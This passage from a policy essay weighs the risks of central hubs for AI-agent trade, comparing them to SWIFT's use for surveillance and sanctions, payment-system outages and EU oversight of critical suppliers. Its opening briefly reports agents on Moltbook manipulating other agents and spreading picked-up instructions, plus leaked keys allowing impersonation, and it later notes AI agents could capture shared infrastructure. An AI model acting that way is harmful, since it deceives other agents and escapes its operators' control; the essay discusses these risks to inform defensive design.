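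The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that a feed can spread such posts faster than an ordinary web page, because agents constantly read and answer one another. But the operator can delete a post for everyone at once.

Identity checks would have stopped some of this. According to Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, the most prolific manipulators were agents whose owners had told them to behave that way. If the platform had known those owners' names, they might have held back, and it could have kept them from returning under new accounts. The checks would not have stopped an honest person's agent from repeating instructions it had picked up elsewhere. They would not have stopped Zenity either, since a security company can easily prove who it is. A rule against following outside links would have worked better in that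 case.

Moltbook's database also leaked agents' access keys, as Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* notes, so someone with a leaked key could have posted under another agent's name. On a transaction hub, the same failure could let a thief place orders that appear to come from thousands of honest businesses. The hub could limit this damage by storing only the public half of each key pair, which can check a signature but not create one.

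### How governments have used SWIFT

A hub that works perfectly can still be dangerous if the wrong people control it. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how countries gain power from networks that most people think of as neutral. New users tend to join the network that already has the most members, so traffic becomes concentrated in a few places. A government with legal authority over one of those places can use the traffic to learn what its rivals are doing, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", after a prison design in which one guard can watch every cell. It can also cut rivals off from the network, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

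SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages, is the main example of both hub failure and misuse. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain payment records from SWIFT, which kept copies of its messages at a data center in Virginia. The public did not learn of this until the press reported it in 2006. SWIFT later stopped storing intra-European messages in the United States, and a 2010 agreement requires Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each American request for data held in Europe.

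The chokepoint effect became visible in 2012, when the EU, under American pressure, required SWIFT to disconnect sanctioned Iranian banks. Many of them returned in 2016 under the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear program. The United States then left the agreement, and in November 2018 SWIFT again suspended several Iranian banks, against the wishes of European governments, which still supported the deal. SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative, but it followed American policy because its members could not risk losing access to the US financial system.

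In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU removed seven Russian banks from SWIFT. It initially spared Sberbank and Gazprombank, which handled payments for the oil and gas that Europe was still buying. Cutting off a participant also hurts those who trade with it, which limits how freely a government can use a chokepoint.

Many people regard these as good uses of SWIFT, and the measures had a legal basis. But a hub's designers cannot build a tool that works only for purposes they approve of. An operator needs to see many transactions to find a ring of colluding sellers and to expel agents quickly to contain an attack. A government that can give orders to the operator gets both abilities.

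An agent hub would also reveal more than SWIFT does. A payment message shows who paid whom and how much. A log of agents' negotiations could also show the highest price a company was prepared to pay, and which suppliers it rejected and why. A government that read the log could tell a domestic company the most a foreign competitor was willing to bid. Encrypting the negotiations would prevent this but would also hide misbehavior from the hub's operator.

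The operator could misuse this information to benefit itself or exclude rivals. An outsider who took over the operator's systems could do the same, and that outsider might be an AI agent. Reid and colleagues include agents that capture shared infrastructure among the failures that concern AI safety researchers.

Misbehavior can also become harder to catch when a government uses a hub to put pressure on others. Russia and China have built their own payment messaging systems, partly to reduce their dependence on SWIFT. If companies expect a government to read or block their agents' trade, they will move some of it elsewhere, and the hub will no longer cover that trade, whether the agents are honest or not.

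Keeping agents on the open web would not remove the problem. Farrell and Newman argue that networks concentrate without anyone planning it, and describe how American intelligence agencies exploited the internet traffic passing through US companies. Agents on the open web already depend on Cloudflare to reach many sites and on stablecoin issuers to pay some sellers. An official hub might be easier to supervise than these companies, because everyone would know in advance how much power it had.

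### What supervision can prevent

Supporters of hubs point out that financial infrastructure has had the same weaknesses for decades and that regulators have learned to manage them. A group of central banks led by the National Bank of Belgium oversees SWIFT, for example. The banks examine its security, reliability and plans for new technology, and press it to fix any problems they find.

Central bank oversight of SWIFT deals with breakdowns better than with political use. When SWIFT told the central banks about the American subpoenas in 2002, they decided the matter was outside their responsibility for financial stability. An agent hub would need a supervisor with a wider mandate, including the power to examine government requests for data. Ideally it would answer to more than one country, since a national supervisor would find it hard to refuse its own government.

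In 2012, central banks and securities regulators agreed on international principles for payment systems and other financial market infrastructures. Operators should offer fair and open access under published criteria and have plans for critical systems to resume within two hours of a disruption. T2 took far longer in February 2025, although it finished the day's business by midnight. The principles are still useful because they provided a clear standard for judging the ECB's performance, and the ECB drew up 20 measures to prevent a repeat. Nobody has agreed on a comparable standard for agent hubs.

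Brazil's experience suggests that supervisors also need to look at the companies around a hub. C&M had the central bank's authorization, yet one employee's login was enough to start the theft. The EU has gone further with its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires financial firms to record their technology contracts in a register. European regulators use the register to identify suppliers that many firms depend on and could not easily replace. In November 2025 they designated the first 19 such suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The regulators can inspect these companies and recommend changes. If a supplier ignores the recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using it.

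That last resort has the same drawback as cutting off C&M, on a larger scale. Regulators would find it very hard to make hundreds of banks leave a major cloud provider, and the provider knows this. The law applies to suppliers only if they serve financial firms, so an agent marketplace for dental equipment might fall outside it even if thousands of clinics depended on it.

### What several linked hubs would cost

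Another option is to have several hubs and let their participants trade with one another. Suppose there are four of equal size, and each is down for ten hours a year at a different time. The total disruption is the same as with one hub that is down for ten hours, but no more than a quarter of participants lose their hub at once, and some of them could use another hub for urgent orders. This works only if the hubs fail independently. If all four rent servers from the same cloud company, one fault could stop them together. Problems can also spread between connected systems. When T2 failed, the euro area's instant payment system, which is connected to it, had partial disruptions for an hour.

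Each hub would also see fewer transactions. Suppose stolen money passes through four accounts in three transfers. A single hub would see all three. With four hubs, each would see only the transfers that its own participants send or receive. If the thieves pick a hub at random for each account, there is a 42 percent chance that no hub sees all three transfers. If they know how the system works, they can make sure that no hub does by using a different one for each account.

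Europe's instant payment system already has a blind spot of this kind. Banks can use it to fund payments in linked clearing systems, and the ECB notes that this traffic is "not visible to the Eurosystem", the group of central banks that runs the instant payment system.

The money laundering experiments suggest that splitting a central view among four hubs might weaken detection only modestly. In Project Hertha, the central view added only a little to what the banks found alone. Four separate hubs would lose some of that gain, but participants would still catch whatever they can find by themselves. Hubs could recover part of the loss through federated learning, as in Project Aurora, without pooling their records.

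If the hubs shared full records instead, they would have as much information as a single hub. But then anyone with access to the combined data, including a government, would have the power that splitting the hub was meant to remove. The hubs could exchange only coded identifiers for agents already under suspicion. This would protect most participants, but it has the same weakness as Europe's rules on pooling bank data, because the four accounts in the chain might not look suspicious to any one hub.

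Linking hubs also makes it harder to control which agents get in. If each hub accepts agents that another has approved, attackers will apply to the one with the weakest checks. The C&M thieves did something similar when they sent much of the stolen money to smaller payment firms that checked their customers less carefully. Linked hubs would need a common minimum standard and some way to suspend a hub that ignored it.

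The four hubs would also have to decide what the others do when one expels an agent. If every hub automatically follows, a hijacked agent loses access everywhere within seconds, but a government that controls one hub can cut a foreign company off from all four. If each hub decides for itself, the company can appeal to the other three, but a hijacked agent has more time to do damage. As a compromise, every hub could suspend the agent immediately for a day or two, then require evidence to keep it out. That would give the other hubs time to tell a security problem from a political one, though an honest company would still lose a day or two of business each time one hub made a false accusation.
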